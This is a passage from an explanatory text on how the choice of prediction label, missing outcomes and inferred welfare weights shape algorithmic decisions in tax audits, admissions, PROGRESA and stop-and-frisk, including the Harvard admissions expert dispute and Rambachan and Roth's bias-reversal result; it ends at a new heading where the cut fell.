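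Of the returns selected for total unpaid tax, 86 per cent understated business income. Some of these filers earn well but hide so much income that they appear to qualify for a benefit for low earners, and they are disproportionately not Black. An overclaim can't exceed the credit's maximum value, while hidden income has no such limit. Returns selected for total unpaid tax had an average of $22,578 in underreported tax, compared with $9,595 for those selected for overclaimed credits.

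Prediction errors widen the gap between the groups. With the credit label, it grows from about 1.1 percentage points under perfect knowledge to about 1.8 with predictions. One possible reason is that the birth certificates the IRS uses to check claims lack the father's details more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The form of the label can also matter. A tax authority could predict the chance that someone has overclaimed, or the amount they overclaimed. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drives the racial gap, though they cite 2022 work by Emily Black and colleagues on how it affects which income groups are audited.

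Both labels record real breaches of tax law, whereas spending is a poor measure of illness. The IRS has to decide which breaches matter more, and Congress doesn't require it to put overclaimed credits first.

### Better predictors are not better labels

More informative features can also improve a score. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested how much they help, using 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Their label was students' average grade in the required first-semester economics and statistics courses. Applicants who never enrolled had no such grades, so the researchers estimated them.

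The researchers trained one model on applicants' earlier grades and the strength of their previous universities, and another that also used scores from the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants. Adding GRE scores raised the share of the variation in later grades that the model explained from 18 to 35 per cent. But when the researchers simulated admitting the top fifth of applicants under each model, the average grade of the admitted class rose only from 3.58 to 3.63 on a four-point scale. The gain fell to 0.03 when both models also used fuller information from transcripts, essays and references.

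Most applicants were far enough above or below the threshold that a better prediction didn't change the decision, and those who swapped places tended to be similarly qualified. The swaps still matter to the applicants. The two models disagreed about 13.4 per cent of applicants, half of whom gained a place and half of whom lost one. Since there were places for only 20 per cent, about a third of the places went to different people, for a gain of a twentieth of a grade point.

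Changing the label for the health score nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected, while all the models remained reasonable predictors. In the admissions study, a much more accurate model barely improved the class on the label the researchers had chosen. A school that wants better decisions may therefore gain more from reconsidering what it predicts than from predicting it more accurately. The programme also values leadership and an interest in public service, and the GRE added even less when Gaebler and colleagues used a composite rating that included these. Whether the test is worth requiring depends partly on what the school is trying to achieve.

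### When a better label is expensive

Organisations often use a proxy because the better label costs too much or doesn't exist. Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with data scientists, described earlier, suggest that this is a normal part of the work. But the harm from using a proxy varies widely.

Changing the outcome that the care-management score predicted took little work. The hospital already had the diagnoses, so it didn't need to collect new records, and the model could keep the same patients, features and training process. Someone did have to think about which records measured health.

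An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, and an audit of any other claimant about $23. If the IRS switched to selecting claimants by total unpaid tax and audited the same number, the share of audits going to claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent, and the total cost would rise nearly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra unpaid tax detected would substantially exceed the extra cost. In the short term, though, the IRS has a fixed number of trained examiners, so it would have to audit fewer claimants.

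Sometimes developers have to predict a short-term outcome because longer records don't exist yet. The liver score's developers didn't have twenty years of follow-up data, but the score kept its short horizon even after longer records became available. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, asks the health service to use those records. Developers who have to start with a short horizon can set a date for revisiting it.

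If collecting a good label for everyone is too expensive, an organisation may still be able to collect one for a sample. Random audits made up only about 2 per cent of IRS audits for the 2014 tax year, but the researchers pooled several years of them to train models on total unpaid tax. Even a sample too small for training can show whether people with equal scores in different groups are equally sick, or have equal amounts of unpaid tax.

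Sometimes nobody can measure the real goal, even in a sample. Narayanan and colleagues count the mismatch between the recorded outcome and the real goal among the flaws that lead them to reject predictive scores in many settings. An employer that can't define a good employee can leave the decision to people, or write a simple formula whose weights it is willing to defend. A transplant service has less freedom, because somebody has to allocate each liver quickly and any rule will favour some patients over others.

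### Combining labels

A programme with several goals can use a label that combines them. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer of the health score, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with spending, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

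A combined label needs weights, and someone has to choose them. In the earlier example, where group B receives 30 per cent less spending at equal need, the health service could use

label = w × illness + (1 − w) × spending

where w is between 0 and 1. A group B patient then gains 0.7 + 0.3w points per unit of illness, and a group A patient gains 1. With w at 0, group B patients must be 43 per cent sicker to get the same score. At 0.5 the figure is 18 per cent, and at 0.8 it is 6 per cent. It reaches zero only when spending no longer counts. A service that also wants to save money therefore has to decide how much extra illness it will require of group B for the sake of those savings.

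The number of chronic conditions and the amount of spending must be on comparable scales before they are added together. Otherwise, adding four or five conditions to $35,000 would produce a label that is almost entirely spending.

The service can choose w after training. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the service can train one model to predict illness and another to predict spending, then combine their predictions using any value of w. Managers can try several values and see who would be selected under each. The weight is then a single visible number, like the threshold in the lending example.

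Adding a label can raise new disagreements, however. The seven patient groups want the liver score to include quality of life on the waiting list, and their statement quotes a patient who waited more than three years and became too ill to work. Under their proposal, a poor quality of life before the transplant would raise a patient's priority. Health economists more often adjust the years gained after treatment for quality, and Narayanan and colleagues warn that this gives disabled people lower priority. A patient whose disability will remain after the transplant could therefore move up the list under the patient groups' proposal but down it under the economists' adjustment.

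## Inferring what past decision-makers valued

An organisation that has to weigh several goals could look for the weights in its past decisions. A welfare ministry that has spent years choosing which families to help has in effect weighed a poor family's gain against a slightly less poor family's, and better health against more schooling. If an analyst could recover those trade-offs from the records, the ministry could inspect them, debate them and perhaps build them into its next scoring system.

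A formula that copies past decisions, like the one at St George's, shows how much each feature raised or lowered a person's place in the ranking, but it doesn't show why. A group can rank high because its members gain more from the help, or because the deciders care more about them than about other people who would gain just as much. Separating these reasons is useful because people who agree about who gains most can still disagree about whose gains should count for more.

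### From a ranking to welfare weights

Take an invented ministry that gives grants to families. A grant adds 300 pesos a month to what a typical family in group A consumes, and 200 pesos for a family in group B. The ministry ranks the A family first, so

A's welfare weight × 300 > B's welfare weight × 200

and A's weight must be more than 0.67 times B's. The ministry might count group A's gains double, equally, or at only 0.7 of group B's. It would produce the same ranking in each case.

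Other comparisons can narrow the range. Some A families may gain only 240 pesos because of something the ministry doesn't care about, such as how many grandparents live with them. If the ministry ranks these families below the B families, A's weight must be less than 200/240, or about 0.83, times B's. In that case, the ministry values a peso for group A less than a peso for group B, even though it ranks the typical A family first.

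Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method. They first estimate how much each household gains, ideally from an experiment. They then assume that the value of helping a household is

V = welfare weight × (b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × gain in health + b₃ × gain in schooling + a)

The welfare weight depends on characteristics such as income and household size. Each b measures how much one kind of gain counts, and a is the value of giving the grant regardless of what it achieves.

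The last step is to find the weights that best explain the ranking. A model called an exploded logit treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the ministry picks its first household from the whole list, its second from those left, and so on. The chance that it picks household i next is

exp(Vᵢ) / (sum of exp(V) over all households still on the list)

If two households remain, with values of 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73 per cent chance of ranking higher. A computer searches for the weights that make the observed ranking most probable. Because the model allows for random error, a few odd placements don't ruin the estimate.

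The method needs a characteristic that changes how much a household gains but not how much its gains count, like the grandparents in the example. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without one, an analyst could attribute the whole ranking to welfare weights rather than benefits, and the model would fit just as well. An analyst who can't defend such a restriction can still assume some of the weights, for example by supposing that only health matters, and estimate the rest.

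### Mexico's PROGRESA

Björkegren and colleagues tried the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 dollars, if they kept up regular school attendance and doctor visits. For an evaluation, the government randomly chose 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to wait until 2000, so comparing the two groups shows the programme's effects. On average, it raised consumption per person by about 16 per cent and reduced sick days among young children, but barely changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

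The researchers then fitted welfare weights to the poverty score that officials had used to rank households, and to a revised score that the government introduced in 2003. In 2023 they also asked 429 Mexican residents how they would prioritise households for help. The table shows the results as percentages, converted from logarithms. Its first column of figures ignores differences in benefit, and the next two allow for them.

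| Characteristic | Priority in 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, 2003 | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +83% | −16% | +6% | +7% |
| Twice the income | −15% | −12% | −5% | −5% |
| One more member | +12% | +11% | +9% | +2% |
| Head ten years older | −18% | −15% | −1% | +4% |
| Head finished middle school | −63% | −52% | −34% | −6% |

Indigenous households ranked far above otherwise similar ones in 1999. But they gained so much more from the money that their gains alone would have justified an even higher place, so the implied welfare weight on them is 16 per cent lower than on other households. (The paper says 17.4 per cent, which is the figure in logarithms.)

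That negative weight becomes positive when the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or when they use only whether a household qualified and ignore its exact rank. In both cases, the weight is still much smaller than the ranking alone suggests. It is safer to conclude that indigenous households received priority mostly because their gains were larger, and that the ranking is not evidence of special concern for them.

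Poorer, larger and less educated households, by contrast, keep most of their priority after the adjustment, so the ranking implies a higher welfare weight on them. The weights also imply trade-offs between characteristics. For two households that would gain equally, one extra member offsets an income about 73 per cent higher.

The estimates for the outcomes are harder to believe. In these estimates, 55 per cent of the programme's value comes from the grant itself, 45 per cent from extra consumption and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling, although policy documents had emphasised the health and education of poor children. The weights on sick days and missed school are also imprecise.

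The separate weight on consumption is also odd because families decide for themselves how to spend the money. Officials who trusted those decisions would value the extra cash and leave the spending to the family. Björkegren and colleagues therefore interpret the consumption weight as a sign of paternalism, meaning that the ranking fits priorities different from the families' own. Residents' survey answers were also consistent with support for paternalism. On average, for example, residents valued improvements in children's health more than they expected the families' own decision-makers to.

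The way officials built the score may explain both results. They first classified households as poor or not poor by income, then used a statistical formula to reproduce that classification from characteristics such as housing, occupation and language. The formula predicted poverty and did not account for how much the children's health would improve. The implied weights therefore describe a ranking based on predicted poverty, and they may not match any official's view of the value of health.

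The researchers describe the residents' answers as similar to the implied weights. The two mostly agree on which traits raise or lower a household's weight, but often differ on how much. The 1999 ranking implies 52 per cent less weight on households whose head had finished middle school, while residents gave them only 6 per cent less. The residents also answered almost 25 years later, so their views are weak evidence of what Mexicans wanted in 1999.

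Even a well-fitted weight can differ from what the officials wanted. If they favoured a group the analyst leaves out of the model, their preference will appear as a weight on something correlated with that group, such as income. The model also assumes only the three measured outcomes mattered. Other research found that families on PROGRESA shared some of the money with neighbours, which would distort the weights if some types of household shared more than others.

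Officials may also have been wrong about how much each family would gain. Suppose the invented ministry ranks an A family and a B family equally. The A family would actually gain 300 pesos and the B family 200, so the implied weight on group A is 0.67 times that on group B. But if the staff believed that both families would gain 200 pesos, they meant to treat the groups equally. An experiment can measure the true gains but not what the staff believed.

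### Goals and errors

This difficulty goes well beyond welfare programmes. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, so that a machine can pursue the goals without imitating the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't reveal the goals of somebody who may be making mistakes. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who reviewed judgmental bootstrapping.)

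One model describes a person by two components. A reward function R assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to how well the action serves the person's goals. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases, turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find R from the equation p(R) = π.

Take an admissions officer who always prefers an applicant from a local school to a stronger applicant from elsewhere. Several explanations fit her choices perfectly:

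- She values local ties and chooses accordingly.
- She values only ability, but overrates applicants from schools she knows.
- She has no goal at all and picks local applicants out of habit.
- She wants to keep local applicants out, and always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

All of these explanations predict the same choice for every pair of files, so watching the officer for longer won't show which is right. In general, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. A college that wanted a program to serve the officer's goals would still need to know which explanation was right, because the program should keep favouring local applicants if it's the first and admit the strongest applicants if it's the second.

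Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually discard silly ones, doesn't rule out the habit or the perverse goal. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once somebody has written down what the officer does, the habit explanation needs almost no further code, because its planner repeats that behaviour and its reward function is zero everywhere. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. It also produces the same behaviour, since minimising the opposite of a goal is the same as maximising the goal.

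A realistic explanation would probably be longer than either, because it has to specify how much the officer overrates familiar schools, whether she does so more for some subjects, and what she would have chosen otherwise. A preference for simple explanations would therefore tend to favour a wrong one.

The proof holds only for programming languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, because the length of a program depends on the language. Most ordinary languages qualify. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by citing the variety of human biases and how much people disagree about what is rational.

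### What else an analyst can use

People often agree when they judge what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. An analyst who wants to recover goals from records has to make such assumptions too.

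The most common assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. They make big mistakes less often than small ones. The exploded logit makes the same assumption about the officials who ranked PROGRESA's households. This assumption works well for random slips but badly for errors that always go in the same direction. If the officer overrates familiar schools in every file, her error will appear in the model as a value she places on them.

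Researchers have also modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated them together with the goals. This can work if the analyst assumes the right bias, but the officer's choices can't confirm that assumption, because a model with a different bias and a different goal would fit them equally well.

The analyst can also ask the decision-makers what they valued. If the officer says she cares only about ability, it is more likely that she overrates familiar schools. But she may want to look good, or may not know why she chooses as she does. People's answers about their values also change with small details, such as the order of the questions.

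Experiments can establish some of the facts. Because PROGRESA's start dates were random, the analyst could measure the benefits instead of guessing them. A college could also experiment by showing some of its officers how well earlier applicants from each school went on to do. If those officers stopped favouring local schools, their earlier choices were probably mistakes. Officers who carried on probably value local ties, though they might distrust the figures. Björkegren and colleagues similarly intend their results to let policymakers see what their own ranking implies and change it if they disagree.

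### The dispute over Harvard's admissions

In a lawsuit against Harvard, two economists studied the same admissions records and came to opposite conclusions. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes racial preferences, accused the university of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University was SFFA's expert, and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, was Harvard's. Each fitted a formula to Harvard's decisions on applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019 and estimated the weight on being Asian American rather than white.

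Among applicants without special connections to the university, Harvard admitted 5.1 per cent of Asian Americans and 4.9 per cent of whites. These overall rates show no sign of a penalty against Asian Americans, but the Asian American applicants had better grades and test scores on average. In the top tenth of applicants on those measures, Harvard admitted 12.7 per cent of Asian Americans and 15.3 per cent of whites.

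*Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) reports how the weight changes as the model holds more features fixed. Each row of the table adds features to those in the row above. From the third row down, the weight applies to men from backgrounds that Harvard didn't class as disadvantaged.

| Features held fixed | Weight on being Asian American |
|---|---|
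| Demographic characteristics | 0.06 |
| Grades and test scores | −0.43 |
| Differences in racial gaps by gender and disadvantage | −0.57 |
| School and neighbourhood | −0.38 |
| Harvard's ratings, except the personal rating | −0.47 |
| The personal rating | −0.33 |

A weight of −0.47 lowers the odds of admission by about 37 per cent. Arcidiacono and colleagues prefer the model in the fifth row, in which being Asian American lowers the chance of admission by 1.02 percentage points on average. Without that penalty, Asian American applicants' chances would rise by about a fifth. Adding the personal rating to the model reduces the penalty to 0.54 percentage points.

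Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, estimated the effect at −0.05 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. He included the personal rating, parents' occupations, applicants' intended careers and interviews with staff. He also fitted a separate model for each year and kept applicants with special connections in the data. He calculated that these changes together removed 92 per cent of the penalty Arcidiacono found.

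The argument was mostly about the personal rating, a score admissions officers gave for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. Asian American applicants did as well as or better than white applicants on most of Harvard's ratings, but 17.6 per cent of them received a high personal rating, compared with 21.3 per cent of white applicants.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a college admits people by academic rating + 2 × personal rating, and that members of one group receive personal ratings half a point lower than other applicants with the same academic rating. A model that includes the personal rating gives the group a weight of 0, and one that omits it gives a weight of −1. Both describe the college's decisions correctly. The right measure of how the college treats the group is 0 if the personal ratings are accurate and −1 if the half-point gap is due to prejudice. The admissions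 decisions are the same in either case, so the analyst needs evidence about the ratings.

Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that bias lowered Asian American applicants' personal ratings at Harvard. These applicants were stronger on the recorded characteristics that usually go with a high personal rating, so it would be surprising if they were much weaker on the unrecorded ones. A similar analysis of the University of North Carolina found no gap in personal ratings between Asian American and white applicants. Card replied that officers also read essays and full letters of recommendation, which are missing from the data. He also called Arcidiacono inconsistent for attributing Asian American applicants' higher-than-predicted academic and extracurricular ratings to real strengths missing from the data, but their lower-than-predicted personal ratings to bias.

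The two also disagreed about whose applications to include. Arcidiacono left out recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants with links to donors, because he thought Harvard judged them differently; coaches lobby for athletes, for example. More than 97 per cent of Asian American applicants were in none of these groups. Card kept the groups because their members compete for the same places, and argued that dropping groups with no sign of a penalty makes a penalty more likely to appear among the remaining applicants. Restoring them reduced Arcidiacono's estimate by 20 per cent.

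Card's model also estimated small positive effects, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for Asian American women and for Asian Americans from California. These groups make up nearly two-thirds of Asian American applicants, and Card thought it implausible that Harvard would discriminate only against the rest. The pattern is evidence against a general hostility to Asian Americans, but weaker evidence against a stereotype that mainly affects men. Arcidiacono's model also estimated a smaller penalty for women than for men.

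Card's conclusion depends more on the personal rating than Arcidiacono's does. According to Arcidiacono and colleagues, removing just that rating from Card's model produces a significant penalty, so Card's conclusion holds only if the rating is fair. Adding the rating to Arcidiacono's model cuts the penalty by about half. His conclusion depends more on the other choices, such as leaving out parents' occupations.

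The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, called each expert's work a "viable econometric model" but preferred a modified version of Card's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Admissions Lawsuit Decision, Analyzed* (2019). Economists filed briefs on both sides of the appeal. One, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020), defended Card's methods as sound and rejected the rival economists' criticisms as not credible. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard on the wider question of whether its way of considering race was lawful.

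### Do past weights have any authority?

Even if analysts could recover exactly what past decision-makers valued, a ministry would still need a reason to keep using those weights. One possible reason is that an elected government's choices have a democratic legitimacy that an analyst's own preferences lack. PROGRESA officials also took their lists of eligible households to community meetings for review. Past decisions may also reflect considerations that people recognise in particular cases but can't put into a rule.

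These reasons support only weights that somebody meant to apply, or would accept if they saw them. The assessors at St George's penalised foreign names year after year, but that consistency was no reason for the school to keep the penalty. PROGRESA's implied weight on indigenous households was probably a by-product of predicting poverty. It also changed sign when the government revised the score in 2003, so a ministry that wanted to follow past policy would first have to choose between the policies before and after the revision.

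Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption. Similarly, an analyst needs an assumption about errors to infer from a ranking what the officials valued, and a ministry needs a moral assumption to decide from those values what it should do now.

Björkegren and colleagues propose a more modest use for their weights, a "value audit" in which a government compares the weights implied by its policy with its stated aims or with what citizens say they want. The government can also choose weights and calculate whom they would favour. If PROGRESA had aimed only to improve school attendance, for instance, it would have prioritised richer and smaller households.

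The researchers also calculated that if every household had had the same welfare weight, Indigenous households would have moved much further up the ranking, and average consumption would have been about 1.6 per cent higher. But less educated households would have lost their priority, and large and poor households would have lost some of theirs.

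## Missing outcomes and when past bias is inherited or reversed

A court that trains a score on missed hearings has useful records for only some of its defendants. Guards brought those who were jailed before trial to court, so their attendance doesn't show whether they would have appeared if free. Lenders see repayment only from applicants they approved, employers see job performance only from people they hired, and police mostly learn who carries contraband by searching. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed.

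The missing outcomes matter because the earlier decision was meant to separate those cases from the recorded ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied a lender in Spain that had approved 1,967 small loans at random. Of these borrowers, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 per cent of those it approved in the usual way. Selection can't account for the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58 per cent, so the random loans must have gone to a riskier pool.

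How much harm missing outcomes do depends on what the deciders knew. If a lender decides only from the facts in its files, approved and rejected applicants with identical files would repay at the same average rate. Statisticians call the rejected applicants' outcomes "missing at random", even though the lender did not reject applicants at random. A model can then learn the right repayment rate for any kind of file that the lender sometimes approved.

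But a loan officer may also have noticed an evasive answer, or a police officer a nervous glance, without recording it. In that case, the people they selected differ from the people they passed over, even when their files are identical. An analyst can rarely check for this, because the data don't include what the officers noticed.

### How bias can reverse

Many people expect a model trained on a biased organisation's records to be biased in the same direction. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that selective labels can produce the opposite. In their model, a police officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search. The officer also gains an extra τ from searching members of a group he dislikes. The payoff from a search is

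Y + τ × R − c

where Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and R is 1 if the person belongs to the group. The officer estimates the chance that Y is 1 from everything he can see, including things that nobody records. He searches a member of the group if that chance is at least c − τ, and anyone else if it is at least c. The more biased he is, the less suspicion he needs.

Suppose some members of the group have identical records. Half of them seem calm and carry contraband with probability 0.2, and half seem nervous and carry it with probability 0.6, so the true rate among them is 0.4. Unbiased officers search anyone whose probability is at least 0.5, which means only the nervous half. A model trained on the results of those searches learns a risk of 0.6 and applies it to the calm half too, because the records don't show who seemed nervous. Officers with a bias of 0.4 search anyone whose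 probability is at least 0.1. They therefore search everyone, and the model learns the true rate of 0.4.

Now suppose the police use the model to choose whom to search, and search everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5. They search the whole group if the data came from unbiased officers, but none of it if the data came from biased ones. Another group that behaves the same way but never faced the bias still has a predicted risk of 0.6, so the police search all of its members.

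The proof works by splitting each person's risk in two. Write μ for the average risk among people with the same records, and u for how much a person's unrecorded behaviour raises or lowers their own risk. Officers search members of the group for whom

u ≥ c − τ − μ

and the model learns μ plus the average u of the people they searched. A larger τ lowers the bar, and everyone it adds has a lower u than the people whom officers were already searching. Adding lower numbers pulls the average down. In the example, u is 0.2 for nervous people and −0.2 for calm ones, so the average u among those searched falls from 0.2 to 0.

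The same result holds in hiring, although a biased employer hires fewer members of the group while biased police search more of them. If half the group has a 0.2 chance of doing a job well and the other half has a 0.6 chance, an unbiased manager who requires a chance of at least 0.1 hires from both halves, and a model trained on their performance learns an average of 0.4. A biased manager who requires 0.5 from this group hires only from the stronger half, so the model learns 0.6 and applies that figure to all later applicants from the group. Likewise, a manager who lowers the bar to help a group also lowers the scores that a later model gives its members.

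Reversal always favours the group, but it doesn't always make predictions more accurate. Police bias moved the prediction towards the true rate of 0.4, while the manager's bias moved it away. A firm that needs a success rate of 0.5 to break even would hire everyone in the group because the predicted rate is 0.6, and lose money.

Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compares the profits from two hiring models, one trained on the performance of people hired in the past and one that copies the past hiring decisions. Under his assumptions, the two are equally profitable at a single level of past prejudice. The performance model earns more below that level, and the copy earns more above it. A firm that inherits very prejudiced records may therefore have a financial reason to keep the prejudice.

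### When the model inherits the bias

Whether bias is reversed also depends on what the model predicts. The police could train it on everyone they stopped to predict whether officers searched them, much as St George's copied its assessors. In the example, unbiased officers search half of the group and biased officers search everyone in it, so bias raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1.

The police could also keep contraband as the label but record everyone officers didn't search as carrying none. With unbiased officers, half of the group has a recorded rate of 0.6 and the other half a rate of zero, for an average of 0.3. With biased officers, the average is 0.4. Rambachan and Roth prove that more bias never lowers either of these predictions. They also note that filling in missing outcomes with zeros is common in some medical applications.

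| Label and training data | Unbiased officers | Biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, people searched | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Search decision, everyone stopped | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contraband, with zero for people not searched | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The last row shows bias inheritance, because the group's predicted risk rises with the officers' bias. Yet the 0.4 from the biased officers' searches is the correct rate, because they search everyone and so no outcomes are missing. Inheritance and reversal describe how a group's treatment changes with past bias, and a model that shows either one can be accurate or inaccurate.

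In bail decisions, the value used to fill in missing outcomes also affects whether a model inherits or reverses a judge's bias. Suppose the same two halves of a group would miss court with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. An unbiased judge releases both, and a biased judge jails the second. The predicted risk is 0.4 under the unbiased judge. Under the biased judge, a model trained only on released defendants predicts 0.2. If the court counts jailed defendants as having appeared, as it does in its records, the prediction drops to 0.1, which reverses the judge's bias. If it assumes that they would all have fled, as the judge presumably feared, the prediction rises to 0.6, which passes the bias on.

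### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their predictions on data from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City programme in which police stopped and questioned pedestrians and sometimes searched them. The data covers more than 4 million stops from 2008 to 2013, including over 350,000 searches. The researchers used only stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic whites. Officers had recorded their reasons for each stop, such as a suspicious object, and the researchers treated these reasons as the information that a later model wouldn't have.

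They kept only the stops that had led to a search, because they knew the result of each one, and split them into two parts. They trained a model on the first part to predict contraband from all the information, including the officers' reasons. They then used it to estimate each person's risk in the second part, and deleted the results of searches where the risk fell below a threshold. By setting a lower threshold for African Americans than for whites, they could create as much bias as they wanted. They always kept the results of half the searches, and African Americans made up between 80 and 95 per cent of that half.

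Finally, they trained the three kinds of model on the remaining data, without the officers' reasons, and counted how many African Americans each model placed in the riskier half. As the bias grew, that number fell for the model trained on search results and rose for the other two, as the theory predicts.

The simulation shows that the mechanism works with realistic records, where people differ in many ways and the models are imperfect. It is not evidence that New York's officers were biased in the way the theory assumes, because the researchers created the bias themselves. They also started from people officers had already searched, so they couldn't observe how often the people officers let go were carrying anything.

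### What reversal depends on

The theory assumes that officers judge risk correctly but are more willing to search one group than another. Some false beliefs have the same effect as this preference. Officers who overestimate the risk of everyone in the group by 0.4 search the same people as officers with a bias of 0.4. But if officers misread behaviour and mistake the group's calm half for the dangerous half, they search only the calm half when they have no further bias, and the model learns a risk of 0.2. With a bias of 0.4, they search everyone and the model learns 0.4, so in this case the group's predicted risk rises with the bias. Purely random errors are less of a problem, and Rambachan and Roth prove that reversal still occurs with them under fairly mild conditions.

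They also assume that the recorded results are true. If biased officers search everyone and falsely report contraband on a third of the people who carry none, the recorded rate is 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 0.6. The model would have learned the same rate from unbiased officers, so the group no longer benefits from the reversal. Arrests and performance ratings often have this fault, because the people who produce the label may share the bias of those who made the selections.

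An analyst who could correct for selection would get 0.4 from either set of officers, with no reversal. The usual correction gives extra weight to searched people whose records resemble those of people who weren't searched. It fails here because calm and nervous people have the same records, and the nervous people carry contraband at a rate of 0.6 however the analyst weights them.

Leaving race out of the model can change the direction of the effect. The reversal continues if the other features identify the group almost perfectly, but otherwise the benefit may go to another group. Suppose the extra African Americans whom biased officers search mostly have recorded features typical of white people. Their lower rate of contraband then reduces the predicted risk for everyone with those features, most of whom are white.

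Above all, reversal requires that the deciders' unrecorded impressions help predict the outcome. If nervous and calm people carried contraband equally often, the model would learn 0.4 from any officers who searched some of them. A 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues provides some evidence on this point. It compared New York City judges with a model that predicted mainly whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants.

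In simulations, decisions based on the model's predictions either cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These estimates depend on how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released, which the researchers inferred partly by comparing lenient and strict judges. A model trained to copy the judges also reduced crime more than the judges did, just as Goldberg's formulas outperformed his clinicians.

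This suggests that what judges notice in the courtroom adds more noise than information, at least for predicting missed hearings. If so, the bail records should be only slightly distorted by judges choosing whom to release based partly on unrecorded impressions, and any reversal of past bias in a model trained on released defendants should be small. Police searches or job interviews could be different.

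### Fairness adjustments that miss the people left out

Even when deciders have no private information and the model's predictions are correct, the model can also disadvantage a group if developers use the incomplete records to check whether it is fair. One common standard, equal opportunity, requires that people who deserve a favourable decision are equally likely to get it in every group. For police searches, innocent people in each group should face the same chance of being searched. Developers can meet the standard by setting a separate threshold for each group.

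Suppose two groups each have 1,000 innocent members. Police have stopped all 1,000 in group B, but only the 200 who looked most suspicious in group A. Developers set a threshold for each group so that police would search 10 per cent of the innocent people in its stop records, which is 20 people in group A and 100 in group B. The other 800 innocent people in group A look less suspicious than those 20, so they fall below the threshold. When police apply the thresholds to the whole city, they therefore search only 2 per cent of group A's innocent members, but 10 per cent of group B's.

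Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the general pattern a "disparate benefit of the doubt". They prove that if past decision-makers needed less evidence to suspect one group than another, a model adjusted for equal opportunity using records of those decisions can still disadvantage the group they suspected more readily. They tested this on the stop-and-frisk data, with a model that predicted whether a search would find a weapon. They set its thresholds so that, among people in the stop records, it would wrongly target 11 per cent of the innocent people in every racial group.

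To estimate what would happen across New York, the study weighted the records so that their mix of races and precincts matched the city's population. The share of innocent people wrongly targeted stayed at 11 per cent for non-Hispanic whites, but rose to 14 or 15 per cent for Black residents and 20 per cent for white Hispanic residents. A stricter adjustment, which also equalised the share of guilty people whom the model missed, narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

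The exact percentages are uncertain because the police have no records of people they never stopped. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each race and precinct, those people looked and behaved like the people officers did stop. That seems unlikely, since officers presumably stopped people for behaving differently from their neighbours. A lender, however, usually keeps the applications it rejected and can compare them directly with those it approved.

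Both papers use the phrase "bias in, bias out" and stop-and-frisk data, but they describe different effects of past bias. Rambachan and Roth show how it changes a group's predicted risk, and Kallus and Zhou show how it misleads developers who set thresholds by error rates. Both effects can occur in the same system. For example, past police bias could lower a group's predicted risk, and developers could then choose a threshold that wrongly targets more of the group's innocent members.

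### Guessing the missing outcomes

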